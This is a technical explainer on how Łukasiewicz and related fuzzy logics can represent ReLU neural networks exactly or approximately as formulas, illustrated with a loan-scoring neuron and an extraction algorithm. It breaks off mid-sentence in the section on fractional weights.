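# Many-valued and fuzzy logics as explanations of neural network decisions

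## What are many-valued logics, and how could one explain a neural network?

Many-valued logics allow a statement more truth values than "true" and "false". Some add a single extra value and others add infinitely many. In fuzzy logics, one of the best studied families, a statement's truth degree can be any number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, also compute with numbers, and engineers can often scale a network's inputs and outputs to lie between 0 and 1. This overlap has led logicians and computer scientists to try to explain a network's decisions by writing the network, or a close approximation of it, as a logical formula.

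Training a neural network produces a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from that list why a particular applicant did not get a loan. Preto and Finger, in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, treat this "black-box problem" as one reason to turn to logic. In their approach, the variables of a formula take the network's inputs as truth degrees, and the truth degree of the whole formula is the network's output.

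### Truth in degrees

Classical logic assumes that every statement is either true or false, but not both. This causes problems with vague words. Marcos, Přenosil and Egré, in *Many-Valued Logic*, give the example of "old": if a person is old, then surely somebody born a nanosecond later is old too. Repeating that step often enough, starting from a 90-year-old, leads to the conclusion that a newborn is old. Degrees of truth avoid this problem by allowing each step to be very nearly true instead of perfectly true. The small losses of truth add up over many steps, so the conclusion ends up false.

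The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz published the first explicit many-valued logic in 1920. It had three values, the third for what is merely possible. In 1930 he and Alfred Tarski extended it to infinitely many values, and "Łukasiewicz logic" now usually means this version. Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, started from sets instead. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) let an object belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1, given by a membership function. For the set of numbers "much greater than 1", he suggested a degree of 0.2 for 10 and 0.95 for 100, and called such a choice precise but subjective. Petr Hájek's 1998 monograph made fuzzy logic a discipline of mathematical logic, with axioms and proofs.

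The term "fuzzy logic" has two meanings. Engineers often use it for any technique that handles degrees, including controllers that run on if-then rules such as "if the room is warm, slow the heater". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry covers the narrower, mathematical kind. Researchers have used both kinds in attempts to explain neural networks.

### What "and" does to two degrees

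Suppose "the applicant's income is high" is true to degree 0.7 and "the applicant's record is long" is true to degree 0.6. Fuzzy logics usually assume that these two degrees determine the degree of truth of "the income is high and the record is long", and they compute it with a function called a t-norm. The order and grouping of the statements must not affect the result. Raising one of the degrees must never lower the result, and combining a statement with a perfectly true one must give the first statement's own degree.

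Many functions meet these conditions. The main ones are

- the minimum: min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6
- the product: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- the Łukasiewicz t-norm: max(0, 0.7 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3

and every other continuous t-norm is a patchwork of these. The gap between 0.6 and 0.3 is large, and it comes from different treatments of a shortfall. Under the minimum only the weakest statement matters, so a long record that is true to degree 0.6 hides any lesser weakness in the income. Under the Łukasiewicz t-norm the shortfalls add up. Income is 0.3 short of full truth and record is 0.4 short, which makes 0.7 in all and leaves 0.3.

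Łukasiewicz logic has this "and" together with an "or" and a "not":

- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), the "or"
- x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1), the "and"
- ¬x = 1 − x, the "not"

Marcos and colleagues admit that the formula for ⊙ may look baffling at first. They recommend starting from ⊕, which adds the two degrees of truth and caps the sum at 1. The operation ⊙ does the same with degrees of falsity. On the values 0 and 1 all of this shrinks to ordinary Boolean logic:

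| x | y | x ⊕ y | x ⊙ y | ¬x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In Łukasiewicz logic, unlike Boolean logic, repeating a statement whose degree is between 0 and 1 changes the result. Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2025), in *Complexity of Abduction in Łukasiewicz Logic*, point out that if p has degree 1/2, then "p and p" has degree 0 and "p or p" has degree 1. Repetition can therefore be used to express numerical thresholds. Their example is a lift whose green light comes on once the load reaches a quarter of capacity. If c is the load as a fraction of capacity, the formula c ⊕ c ⊕ c ⊕ c has degree 1 exactly when c is at least 1/4. Minimum and maximum cannot do this, since "p and p" under the minimum is just p, but Łukasiewicz logic can still define both from ⊕ and ¬.

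### Neurons and layers

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A very common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves other totals unchanged. The clipped ReLU, min(1, max(0, x)), sometimes called the truncated identity, also turns totals above 1 into 1. Its output is always a number from 0 to 1, so it can serve as a truth degree.

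Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, work through a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons in the middle and one clipped ReLU neuron at the end. The middle neurons compute (4/3)x1 − x2 and x1 − x2 + 1/2 before activation. For inputs 1/8 and 1/2, these are −1/3 and 1/8, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 1/8. The last neuron adds these two values and a bias of 1/2, so the network outputs 5/8. Feedforward ReLU networks in practical use have far more neurons but consist of the same steps.

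In Łukasiewicz logic, each of the connectives "or", "and" and "not" is a single neuron with the clipped ReLU, σ, as its activation function. "Or" is σ(x + y), "and" is σ(x + y − 1), and "not" is σ(1 − x). The weights are all 1 or −1, and each bias is 0, 1 or −1.

### A loan-scoring neuron

Consider a single neuron that scores loan applications. It has three inputs, each from 0 to 1: the degree to which the applicant's income is high (x1), the degree to which the applicant's debt is high (x2), and the degree to which the credit record is long (x3). It computes

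σ(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1).

This neuron is equal, for all inputs from 0 to 1, to the formula

x1 ⊙ (x3 ⊙ ¬x2),

or in English "high income and long record and not high debt". The equality comes from Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, who derive it mechanically from the weights. In their paper it is a bare piece of algebra, and the loan story is only an illustration.

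For an applicant with x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.2 and x3 = 0.8, the neuron gives 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5. In the formula, ¬x2 is 0.8, so x3 ⊙ ¬x2 is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The whole formula is then x1 ⊙ 0.6, which gives the same value as the neuron, 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5.

The formula makes it easy to see that if debt is high to degree 1, then ¬x2 is 0 and so is the score, whatever the income. It also makes this applicant's score easy to explain, as a loss of 0.1 for income, 0.2 for record and 0.2 for debt.

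But the English sentence is less precise than the formula, because it doesn't specify which "and" is meant. With the minimum as "and", this applicant would score 0.8, and with the product, 0.576. Only the Łukasiewicz "and" reproduces the neuron. It is also strict. An applicant with income 0.6, record 0.6 and debt 0.4 is on the favourable side of 0.5 on every count but scores 0, because the three shortfalls of 0.4 add up to more than 1. A reader who sees only "high income and long record and not high debt" might well expect a less strict rule. Whether people reason with degrees in this way is an empirical question.

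The formula's inputs also depend on someone's decision about which salary counts as "high to degree 0.9", and the formula doesn't explain that decision.

### Why a truth degree is not a probability

A truth degree is different from a probability. Preto and Finger note that people commonly interpret the output of a yes-or-no network as the probability of a "yes", which would make the applicant's 0.5 an even chance of repayment. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, first presented in 1995, explain that fuzzy logic deals with vague statements that may be more or less true, while probability measures how strongly one believes sharp statements that are simply true or false. For example, "The income is high" can be half true of a person even if we know their exact salary. By contrast, "The applicant will repay in full" will turn out true or false, and 0.5 then expresses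 ignorance about which.

Probabilities and truth degrees also combine differently. Suppose that 70 of 100 applicants earn above some fixed sum and 60 of the 100 have no debt. Between 30 and 60 applicants then meet both conditions, and exactly 42 do if the conditions are independent. As proportions, 30, 60 and 42 are the three answers that the t-norms gave for 0.7 and 0.6, but none of the t-norms is right in general. Hájek and colleagues stress that the probabilities of two statements do not determine the probability that both are true. By contrast, the truth degrees of two statements can determine the truth degree of their conjunction, and the mainstream fuzzy logics require that they do.

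Hájek and colleagues nevertheless connect truth degrees with probability. They observe that "p is probable" is itself a vague statement, and they set its truth degree equal to the probability of p. This distinguishes "p is probable and q is probable" from "it is probable that p and q". The distinction matters for explaining a network whose inputs or outputs are really probabilities. A Łukasiewicz formula may still compute the right number, but a reader who takes its ⊙ for the "and" of probability theory will misread it.

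### Three ways to bring logic to a network

The loan formula translates the neuron exactly, in the sense that both give the same output for every possible input. Zhang and Bölcskei do this for whole networks, and Preto and Finger call the result a "logical twin". In the same line of work, *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) uses two logics that extend Łukasiewicz's. *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) also translates the training process into a chain of logical deductions.

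One can also leave the network unchanged and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its behavior. Someone might observe the loan neuron, count a score of 0.5 or more as an approval, and propose the rule "approve if income and record are at least 0.8 and debt is at most 0.2". The rule is short and often right, but it wrongly approves an applicant with income 0.8, record 0.8 and debt 0.2, who scores 0.4, and wrongly rejects one with perfect income and record and a debt of 0.4, who scores 0.6. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes surrogates that match the network on a finite set of samples from those that must equal it on every input. A surrogate of the second kind is close to a translation of the network, though it may have a very different form.

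Surrogates can be global, imitating the network everywhere, or local, imitating it near one input. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, show that narrower coverage allows a better trade-off between simplicity and closeness to the network. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), "pedagogical" rule-extraction methods treat the network as a whole and learn from its outputs, while "decompositional" methods use its weights and internal structure and typically work only on very small networks.

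The remaining option is to build the network out of logical operations, so that its parts already have a logical reading when training ends. Inoue and Kozhemiachenko mention several "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural learning with symbolic knowledge and take their semantics from fuzzy logic. This design avoids the problem of extraction, but it doesn't explain a network that somebody already relies on, and the logical network may learn its task less well.

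### What to measure

The expressiveness of a logic is the range of functions its formulas can produce. A formula that contains only minimum, maximum and 1 − x always returns one of its inputs, 1 minus one of its inputs, 0 or 1. For the inputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, it therefore cannot return 0.5, as the loan neuron does, so no such formula, however long, equals the neuron.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an explanation gives the same output as the network. If the surrogate rule above agrees with the neuron on 92 of 100 applicants, its fidelity on those applicants is 0.92. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses this definition for classification, and 1 minus the average relative error for numerical outputs. The result depends on which inputs are tested. Some methods reviewed in *Unifying VXAI* (2025) test local surrogates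 only near a single real or synthetic input. An exact translation has fidelity 1 by construction, so fidelity cannot distinguish a good exact translation from a useless one.

An explanation with high fidelity to a network can still be inaccurate about the world. In a medical insurance example from *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate matched a network closely (0.92 on the paper's scale) but did worse at predicting the actual costs. High fidelity also does not guarantee that the explanation names the right reasons. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which rule-based explainers failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew.

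Formula length, as Zhang and Bölcskei count it, is the number of occurrences of variables in a formula written out in full. The loan formula has length 3, and so does (x1 ⊙ ¬x1) ⊕ x2, where x1 counts twice. Length is easy to measure, and beyond some length nobody could read the formula.

An explanation takes computation both to produce and to query. Scoring one applicant with a formula is quick, but finding out whether any applicant with debt above 0.6 could reach a score of 0.5 is harder. For the loan neuron, none could, because the debt alone subtracts more than 0.5. With thousands of neurons, the same sort of question can require a very long search.

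The last criterion is human understanding, where the usual practice is weakest. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that a model's size can stand in for how well people understand it, but size is a poor substitute for asking them. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes the direct alternatives, which are tests with experts on the real task and tests with non-experts. A formula can meet every other criterion and still be hard for people to understand. Preto and Finger, whose translations aim at exactness, acknowledge that logical formulas are not always open to human interpretation, "especially when they are large".

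## Which networks can be written exactly as logical formulas?

The loan neuron's output equals the value of a Łukasiewicz formula for every input, but its weights are unusually simple. A network with a weight such as 0.37 usually needs a richer logic to be written exactly. A network with curved activation functions generally has no exact formula in any logic whose connectives only add, multiply and clip.

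### Integer weights

In 1951, Robert McNaughton proved which functions Łukasiewicz formulas can express. They are the continuous functions from [0,1]^n to [0,1] made up of finitely many linear pieces, each of the form m1x1 + … + mnxn + b with integers m1, …, mn and b. Logicians now call them McNaughton functions.

A small example is the "hat" function that Zhang and Bölcskei use. It rises as 2x while x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as 2 − 2x. Its formula is

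(x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

For x = 0.3, x ⊕ x is 0.6 and x ⊙ x is 0, so the result is 0.6 ⊙ 1 = 0.6. For x = 0.8, x ⊕ x is 1 and x ⊙ x is 0.6, so the result is 1 ⊙ 0.4 = 0.4. In two-valued logic the same formula is always false.

Łukasiewicz formulas are built from variables using negation and "or". A variable x is a linear piece with coefficient 1. Negation turns a piece p into 1 − p, and the "or" of two pieces p and q is either p + q or 1. These steps only add and subtract integers and never introduce a jump, so every formula gives a continuous function whose pieces have integer coefficients. This excludes a function as simple as x/2. A quick test is to set every input to 0 or 1. A piece with integer coefficients then has an integer value, so a Łukasiewicz formula must return 0 or 1, but x/2 is 1/2 at x = 1.

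Integer coefficients are also enough. Any linear piece with integer coefficients, clipped between 0 and 1, has a formula, which can be found by removing variables from the piece one step at a time. Every McNaughton function combines such clipped pieces using minimum and maximum, both of which Łukasiewicz logic can define. For instance, the hat function is the minimum of min(1, 2x) and min(1, 2 − 2x), so another formula for it is (x ⊕ x) ∧ (¬x ⊕ ¬x), where ∧ stands for the minimum.

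The continuity requirement excludes yes-or-no decisions. The loan neuron's score has a formula, but the decision to approve scores of 0.5 or more does not, because it jumps from 0 to 1. Repeating the score's formula, φ, still gives a way to state the condition for approval, as it did for the lift's green light. The loan is approved exactly when φ ⊕ φ has degree 1.

Zhang and Bölcskei proved that ReLU networks with integer weights and biases match the McNaughton functions exactly, provided that their inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. Every such network has a Łukasiewicz formula and every formula has such a network, whatever the number of layers. The match concerns the function a network computes and not its individual weights. Halving a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, so a network with fractional weights may still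 compute a McNaughton function. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, added that if two integer-weight networks compute the same function, the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic suffice to turn the formula of one into the formula of the other. (They exclude certain degenerate networks.)

### Rational and real weights

Training rarely produces integer weights unless the designers force it to. The two-input network of Preto and Finger, for example, has a weight of 4/3 and two biases of 1/2. For the inputs 0 and 1, both middle neurons output 0, so the last neuron outputs only its bias, 1/2. By the test above, no Łukasiewicz formula equals this network.

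Brunella Gerla's Rational Łukasiewicz logic, from 2001, fills this gap. It adds an operation δn for each positive integer n, which divides a truth degree by n. The average of two degrees x1 and x2 is then δ2x1 ⊕ δ2x2. Combining division with repetition gives other fractions. For example, the neuron σ(3x/2) equals half of σ(3x) plus half of σ(3x − 1), which both have integer coefficients. The formulas of this logic express exactly the continuous functions with finitely many linear pieces and rational coefficients. According to *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training*, Gerla, Paolo Amato and Antonio Di Nola later proved that a class of multilayer networks with clipped ReLUs computes the same functions.

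Preto and Finger avoid the division operations. They keep plain Łukasiewicz logic and attach side conditions to the formula. To obtain the constant 1/3, they introduce an extra variable Z and require that

Z ↔ ¬(Z ⊕ Z)

has degree 1, which happens exactly when both sides have the same degree. The only solution is Z = 1/3. McNaughton's theorem still holds, because the formula has integer coefficients in all its variables, including the extra ones, and the fractions come from the conditions. The advantage is that existing programs for reasoning in Łukasiewicz logic work on the result without modification. The drawback is that nobody can understand the formula without also reading its side conditions.

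Division by integers cannot produce a weight such as 1/√2. Di Nola and Leuştean (2013), in *Łukasiewicz logic and Riesz spaces*, studied a logic that can. Riesz logic, as it is often known, has an extra connective for every real number r from 0 to 1, which in effect multiplies a truth degree by r. They proved that its formulas express exactly the continuous functions from [0,1]^n to [0,1] with finitely many linear pieces and real coefficients. Larger multiples again come from repetition. In an example from Zhang and Bölcskei, the neuron σ(x1/√2 − 2x2) becomes

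(1/√2)x1 ⊙ ¬(x2 ⊕ x2).

Di Nola, Gerla and Leuştean linked this logic to networks with clipped ReLUs and real weights, and Zhang and Bölcskei extended both the rational and the real correspondence to ordinary ReLU networks. Integer, rational and real coefficients each correspond to their own logic, and *An analysis of the logic of Riesz Spaces with strong unit* (2016) lists the three function classes.

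But part of this gain in expressiveness comes from copying the network's numbers into the formula. In plain Łukasiewicz logic, a weight of 2 becomes a repeated statement. In Riesz logic, a weight of 0.7071 becomes the connective "0.7071 times", which is no easier to interpret than the original weight.

### Inputs outside the range from 0 to 1

All of these results assume inputs between 0 and 1. In May 2026, Damian Heiman, Antti Kuusisto and Esko Turunen of Tampere University dropped that assumption in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*. Their neurons can take any real numbers as inputs and use the ordinary ReLU, even in the output layer. The paper uses Rational Pavelka logic, which adds a constant for every rational truth degree to Łukasiewicz logic and goes back to Jan Pavelka's work in the 1970s.

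Truth degrees lie between 0 and 1, so the method first rescales every number. It fixes a bound k and represents a number x by the degree (k + x)/2k. With k = 10, the number −10 becomes 0, the number 0 becomes 1/2, and 10 becomes 1. A formula matches a network "up to scaling" if it maps the network's rescaled inputs to its rescaled output.

Suppose that a network adds 3 and −4, which have degrees 0.65 and 0.3. The degree 1/2 represents zero, so the formula adds the two degrees and subtracts 1/2, which gives 0.45, the degree for −1. The ReLU becomes the maximum of a degree and 1/2, and a change of sign becomes ¬.

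Plain Łukasiewicz logic fails at this because it has no constant 1/2. Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen give a short proof for addition. If some Łukasiewicz formula simulated x + y, then replacing y with ¬x, which represents −x, would give a formula that simulates x − x, so its degree would always be 1/2. By McNaughton's theorem no such formula exists, because a constant 1/2 does not have integer coefficients. A similar substitution shows that no formula simulates ReLU(x) on its own. The logic can still simulate some functions under the scaling, such as k − ReLU(x − y), which corresponds to the Łukasiewicz "if x then y".

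A large enough k exists for every bounded range of inputs, but no single formula covers all real numbers. The k in the proof also grows exponentially with the length of the expression for the network. This crowds the inputs' truth degrees around 1/2, which makes them hard to interpret. Translating formulas into networks requires no scaling.

The theorem states that ReLU networks with rational weights have the same expressive power, up to scaling, as Rational Pavelka logic. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong. Rational Pavelka logic adds constants but not division, so the coefficients of its variables are still integers. With the same bound k for input and output, no formula of this logic can match the neuron ReLU(x/2), because its degree would have to change half as fast as the degree of its input. The proof multiplies the whole network by a common denominator D to make the weights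 integers, which works if the inputs are shrunk with the bound kD and the output with the bound k. The equivalence also holds with a single bound for a somewhat larger logic in the same paper, in which a constant may multiply a statement. That version extends to real weights if the logic has real constants.

The paper also covers ReLU-polynomials, which are expressions in which variables can multiply each other, such as ReLU(x + xy) + y. Ordinary ReLU networks never multiply one variable by another, though the attention layers of language models do multiply signals, among other operations. ReLU-polynomials match Rational Pavelka logic with the product t-norm added, again up to scaling. The product t-norm alone does not simulate multiplication, because the product of two truth degrees is never larger than either factor, while 3 × 4 is larger than both. The paper therefore constructs a more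 elaborate connective for multiplication.

Rational Pavelka logic needs infinitely many constants, while the logic ŁΠ½ (named for Łukasiewicz, product and one half) has a finite vocabulary: the Łukasiewicz connectives, the product, a form of division, and the constant 1/2. It can build every other rational degree from these. For example, 1/4 is 1/2 × 1/2, 3/4 is 1/2 ⊕ 1/4, and 2/3 is 1/2 divided by 3/4. Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen allow division only between constants, since dividing by a variable would make the logic too expressive to match the networks. Under that restriction, ŁΠ½ has the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka logic with product, though its formulas are sometimes much longer because of the smaller vocabulary.

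### Logics without addition

Zadeh originally used the minimum, the maximum and 1 − x to combine fuzzy sets. These operations are easier to read than ⊕ and ⊙, but formulas built from them cannot average because they can only select or negate an input. For example, no such formula returns 0.7 for the degrees 0.6 and 0.8. Every such formula is equivalent to a minimum of maximums of plain and negated inputs, so a given number of inputs allows only finitely many different functions. Adding further constants to the logic only adds those constants to the possible outputs.

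At almost every point, the output of a formula built from minimum and maximum follows at most one input, and small changes to the others have no effect. A neuron that adds several weighted inputs responds to all of them, unless its activation function has clipped the total. The formula can therefore identify one decisive condition but cannot show how several moderate ones add up.

Plain Łukasiewicz logic cannot express the average of two inputs either, because the average has coefficients of 1/2. For the inputs 1 and 0, its formulas return 0 or 1, so they miss the average by 1/2, as formulas in minimum and maximum do. But the logic can add and subtract, so it can express every neuron with integer weights and a clipped ReLU. With division, it can express the rest too.

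The table lists what each logic can express. "Linear pieces" means a continuous function from [0,1]^n to [0,1] with finitely many of them.

| Logic | Functions | Matching networks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum, 1 − x | At each point 0, 1, an input, or 1 minus an input | Only networks that select or negate inputs |
| Łukasiewicz | Linear pieces, integer coefficients | ReLU, integer weights, values from 0 to 1 |
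| Rational Łukasiewicz | Linear pieces, rational coefficients | ReLU, rational weights, values from 0 to 1 |
| Riesz | Linear pieces, real coefficients | ReLU, real weights, values from 0 to 1 |
| Rational Pavelka | Linear pieces, integer coefficients for the variables, rational constant terms | ReLU, rational weights, any bounded range of inputs, with separate scales for inputs and output |
| Rational Pavelka with product, or ŁΠ½ with division only between constants | Sums, products and clipping of inputs and rational constants | ReLU-polynomials, any bounded range of inputs, after scaling |

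### Curved activation functions

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−t), is an older activation function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. No stretch of it is straight, so no function with finitely many linear pieces can equal it. Adding products does not help, because no stretch of the sigmoid is a polynomial either.

Networks that cannot be written exactly as formulas can still be approximated. Preto and Finger cite a theorem that functions with linear pieces and rational coefficients can come as close as desired to any continuous function. Sixteen linear pieces of width 1 are enough to stay within about 0.012 of a single sigmoid from t = −8 to t = 8, and halving the width cuts the error to about a quarter. In a deep network, however, each neuron's error passes through the weights of the next layer, which can enlarge it. The resulting formula is a surrogate, so it needs either a proven bound on its error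 or the same fidelity tests as any other surrogate. Preto and Finger describe this approach to networks as still little explored.

Castro and Trillas (1998), in *The logic of neural networks*, proved that multilayer feedforward networks with curved activation functions are equivalent to linear combinations of Łukasiewicz propositions, without approximating the activation functions. The networks apply a squashing function, which maps any number into a bounded range, at every layer, and the representation applies squashing to the propositions too. Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen call this "not quite a straightforward logical characterisation", which seems fair, because the squashing function and the final weighted sum are not part of the logic and the propositions alone do not determine the network's output.

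### Rounding on real computers

The theorems about fuzzy logics all assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually store a network's weights and signals as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each step. Such a network has only finitely many possible inputs, so one could list the output for each and write the list as formulas of ordinary two-valued logic, with the input bits as variables. Describing the network exactly therefore doesn't require a many-valued logic.

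Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto (2023), in *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks*, strengthened this objection. They consider it trivial that some Boolean description exists if its size does not matter, and they prove a bound on the size. Their method translates a floating-point network with piecewise polynomial activation functions into a program of Boolean rules. Each rule updates one bit, and all the rules run in parallel, in repeated rounds. For a fixed number format and fixed limits on the activation functions, the size of the program grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and connections. The factor of proportion may be large, since for numbers with 24 binary digits their general upper bound is about 360,000 per connection, times an unspecified constant.

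Ahvonen and colleagues also found that rounding can change what a network can compute. With exact numbers, a network whose activation function leaves every number unchanged can only compute linear functions. With floating-point numbers, such a network can simulate any other network in their setting, because rounding is not linear. In the common 32-bit format, for example, adding 100,000,000 to 1 and then subtracting it gives 0. A Łukasiewicz formula therefore equals the network as its designers specified it, but the running program may differ slightly, which could reverse a decision near a threshold.

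Two-valued logic can describe every network that runs on floating-point numbers, including its rounding errors. But such a description makes a poor explanation because its variables are single bits. People ask whether a loan applicant's income is high, not whether its fifth bit is 1.

A logic with finitely many truth values can still have more than two. *Knowledge Extraction and Knowledge Integration Governed by Łukasiewicz Logics* (Leandro, 2016) uses the fact that applying the Łukasiewicz connectives to values in the set 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 always gives another value in the set. The result is a logic with n + 1 truth values. With n = 4, for example, 3/4 ⊙ 1/2 is 1/4. If a network has integer weights and its inputs all come from such a set, every intermediate result is also a multiple of 1/n. A computer that stores these multiples as whole numbers never has to round, as long as they fit in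 its memory format, so the Łukasiewicz formula also equals the running program. Fractional weights bring the rounding back, since half of 1/4 is not a multiple of 1/4.

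## How is a formula extracted from a trained network?

McNaughton's theorem guarantees that a network with integer weights has a formula, but it does not provide the formula. Zhang and Bölcskei derive it from the weights in three steps: they turn every ReLU into clipped ReLUs, translate each neuron into a small formula, and insert the small formulas into one another. The steps are easiest to follow with integer weights, and fractional weights change only the second step.

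The method works on values from 0 to 1, so a network that takes inputs such as ages or salaries must be rescaled first. Zhang and Bölcskei note that if real weights are allowed, the rescaling can be built into the network's weights and biases for any bounded range of inputs.

### Clipping the neurons

An ordinary ReLU can output 1.3, which is not a truth degree. Two clipped ReLUs can do the same job together, because

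ReLU(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1)

for every total t up to 2. At t = 1.3, the first term gives 1 and the second gives 0.3. If the total can reach 3, a third term σ(t − 2) is necessary, and so on.

The number of terms depends on the largest total the neuron can receive. With inputs between 0 and 1, this is at most the bias plus all the positive weights. In Zhang and Bölcskei's example, one of the two first-layer neurons computes x1 + 2x2 − 1 before activation. This total can reach 2, so two clipped neurons with biases −1 and −2 replace the original neuron. The other neuron computes −2x1 + 1, which never exceeds 1, so only its activation function has to change.

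Each copy keeps the original neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so the next layer receives the same sum as before. The signals entering that layer again lie between 0 and 1, so the same bound works there. The bound can be too high because it is calculated as if the neurons in a layer were independent, although they all depend on the same inputs. This adds some neurons that always output 0, but it causes no errors. The output neuron also gets a clipped ReLU, which doesn't change its output because that was already between 0 and 1.

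### Removing one unit of weight at a time

After the first step, every neuron has the form σ(f), where f is a sum of inputs with integer weights and an integer bias. The second step depends on one identity:

σ(f) = (σ(f − x1) ⊕ x1) ⊙ σ(f − x1 + 1).

One step of the extraction replaces a neuron with two simpler ones, in which the weight of x1 is smaller by 1. Zhang and Bölcskei take this step from work on Łukasiewicz logic by Alan Rose and J. Barkley Rosser (1958) and Daniele Mundici (1994).

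To see why it holds, write r for the value of f − x1 at some input.

- If r is between 0 and 1, then σ(r + 1) is 1 and has no effect. What remains is r ⊕ x1 = min(1, r + x1), which is σ(f).
- If r is between −1 and 0, then σ(r) is 0, so the right side is x1 ⊙ (r + 1) = max(0, x1 + r), which is again σ(f).
- If r is at least 1, both sides are 1, and if r is at most −1, both are 0.

Applying the identity repeatedly removes the positive weights. If a weight is negative, the rule σ(f) = ¬σ(1 − f) is first used to flip its sign. The process stops at constant neurons, such as σ(x − 1), which is 0 for every x up to 1.

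The loan neuron, σ(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1), takes only a few lines. Removing x1 gives

(σ(−x2 + x3 − 1) ⊕ x1) ⊙ σ(−x2 + x3).

The total −x2 + x3 − 1 is never positive, so the first σ is 0, and 0 ⊕ x1 is just x1. This leaves x1 ⊙ σ(−x2 + x3). Removing x3 from the remaining neuron gives

(σ(−x2) ⊕ x3) ⊙ σ(−x2 + 1).

Here σ(−x2) is 0 and σ(1 − x2) is ¬x2, so the neuron is x3 ⊙ ¬x2. The result is the loan formula,

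x1 ⊙ (x3 ⊙ ¬x2).

For income 0.7, debt 0.1 and record 0.6, the neuron gives 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The formula gives the same value, since x3 ⊙ ¬x2 is 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5, and 0.7 ⊙ 0.5 is 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2.

The order of removal affects the wording of the formula. In their later paper, Zhang and Bölcskei always remove the first remaining variable, so they flip the sign of x2 before removing x3. The same neuron then gives a different but equally correct formula, x1 ⊙ ¬(¬x3 ⊕ x2), or "high income, and neither a short record nor high debt".

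Few neurons come out as neatly as this one. Suppose that the bank relaxes its rule by changing the bias from −1 to 0. The neuron σ(x1 − x2 + x3) then becomes

((x3 ⊙ ¬x2) ⊕ x1) ⊙ (x3 ⊕ ¬x2).

Record and debt now each appear twice in the formula, and no short English sentence expresses it, although the neuron is no more complicated than before.

### Putting the pieces together

The hat function needs more than one neuron, so it shows the third step. Zhang and Bölcskei start from the network

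ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1).

The total 2x can reach 2, so the first ReLU becomes σ(2x) + σ(2x − 1). The total 2x − 1 never exceeds 1, so the second ReLU becomes σ(2x − 1), which still has the outgoing weight −2. One of the two negative copies of σ(2x − 1) cancels the positive one, and the network is now

σ(σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1)).

The identity turns each of the three neurons into a formula:

- σ(2x) = x ⊕ x
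- σ(2x − 1) = x ⊙ x
- σ(y1 − y2) = y1 ⊙ ¬y2

where y1 and y2 stand for the outputs of the first two neurons. Substituting the first two formulas for y1 and y2 in the third gives

(x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

At x = 0.6, the network computes 1.2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. In the formula, x ⊕ x is 1 and x ⊙ x is 0.2, so the result is 1 ⊙ 0.8 = 0.8.

The cancellation before the second step is optional. Without it, the output neuron has three inputs, and the same method still gives a correct formula, but x occurs in it 18 times instead of 4.

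In a deeper network, the substitution continues layer by layer until only the original inputs remain. The resulting formula can hide the network's structure. Zhang and Bölcskei compare two networks that both compute max(0, 6x − 5), one with two neurons in its first layer and the other with one. Both formulas consist of six copies of x joined by ⊙ and differ only in their brackets. They therefore propose stopping after the second step and keeping a "substitution graph", a diagram of the clipped network with a small formula at every neuron. This graph contains enough information to reconstruct the original network exactly.

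The graph is also easier to inspect, since each formula in it covers a single neuron. But most variables in these formulas are outputs of other neurons, and the extraction doesn't give them descriptive names. A reader can follow the "and" and the "not" in y1 ⊙ ¬y2 without knowing what y1 or y2 represents.

Zhang and Bölcskei published a Python program that handles all three kinds of weights. The networks in their experiments were built from the hat function and from randomly generated formulas, not trained on data. For functions of one variable, they confirmed that each extracted formula computed the same function as the original. These experiments test the algorithm well but give little evidence of what formulas extracted from a trained network look like.

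### Fractional weights

For rational weights, Zhang and Bölcskei split each clipped neuron into several neurons with integer weights. Let s be the least common denominator of the neuron's weights and bias. Then

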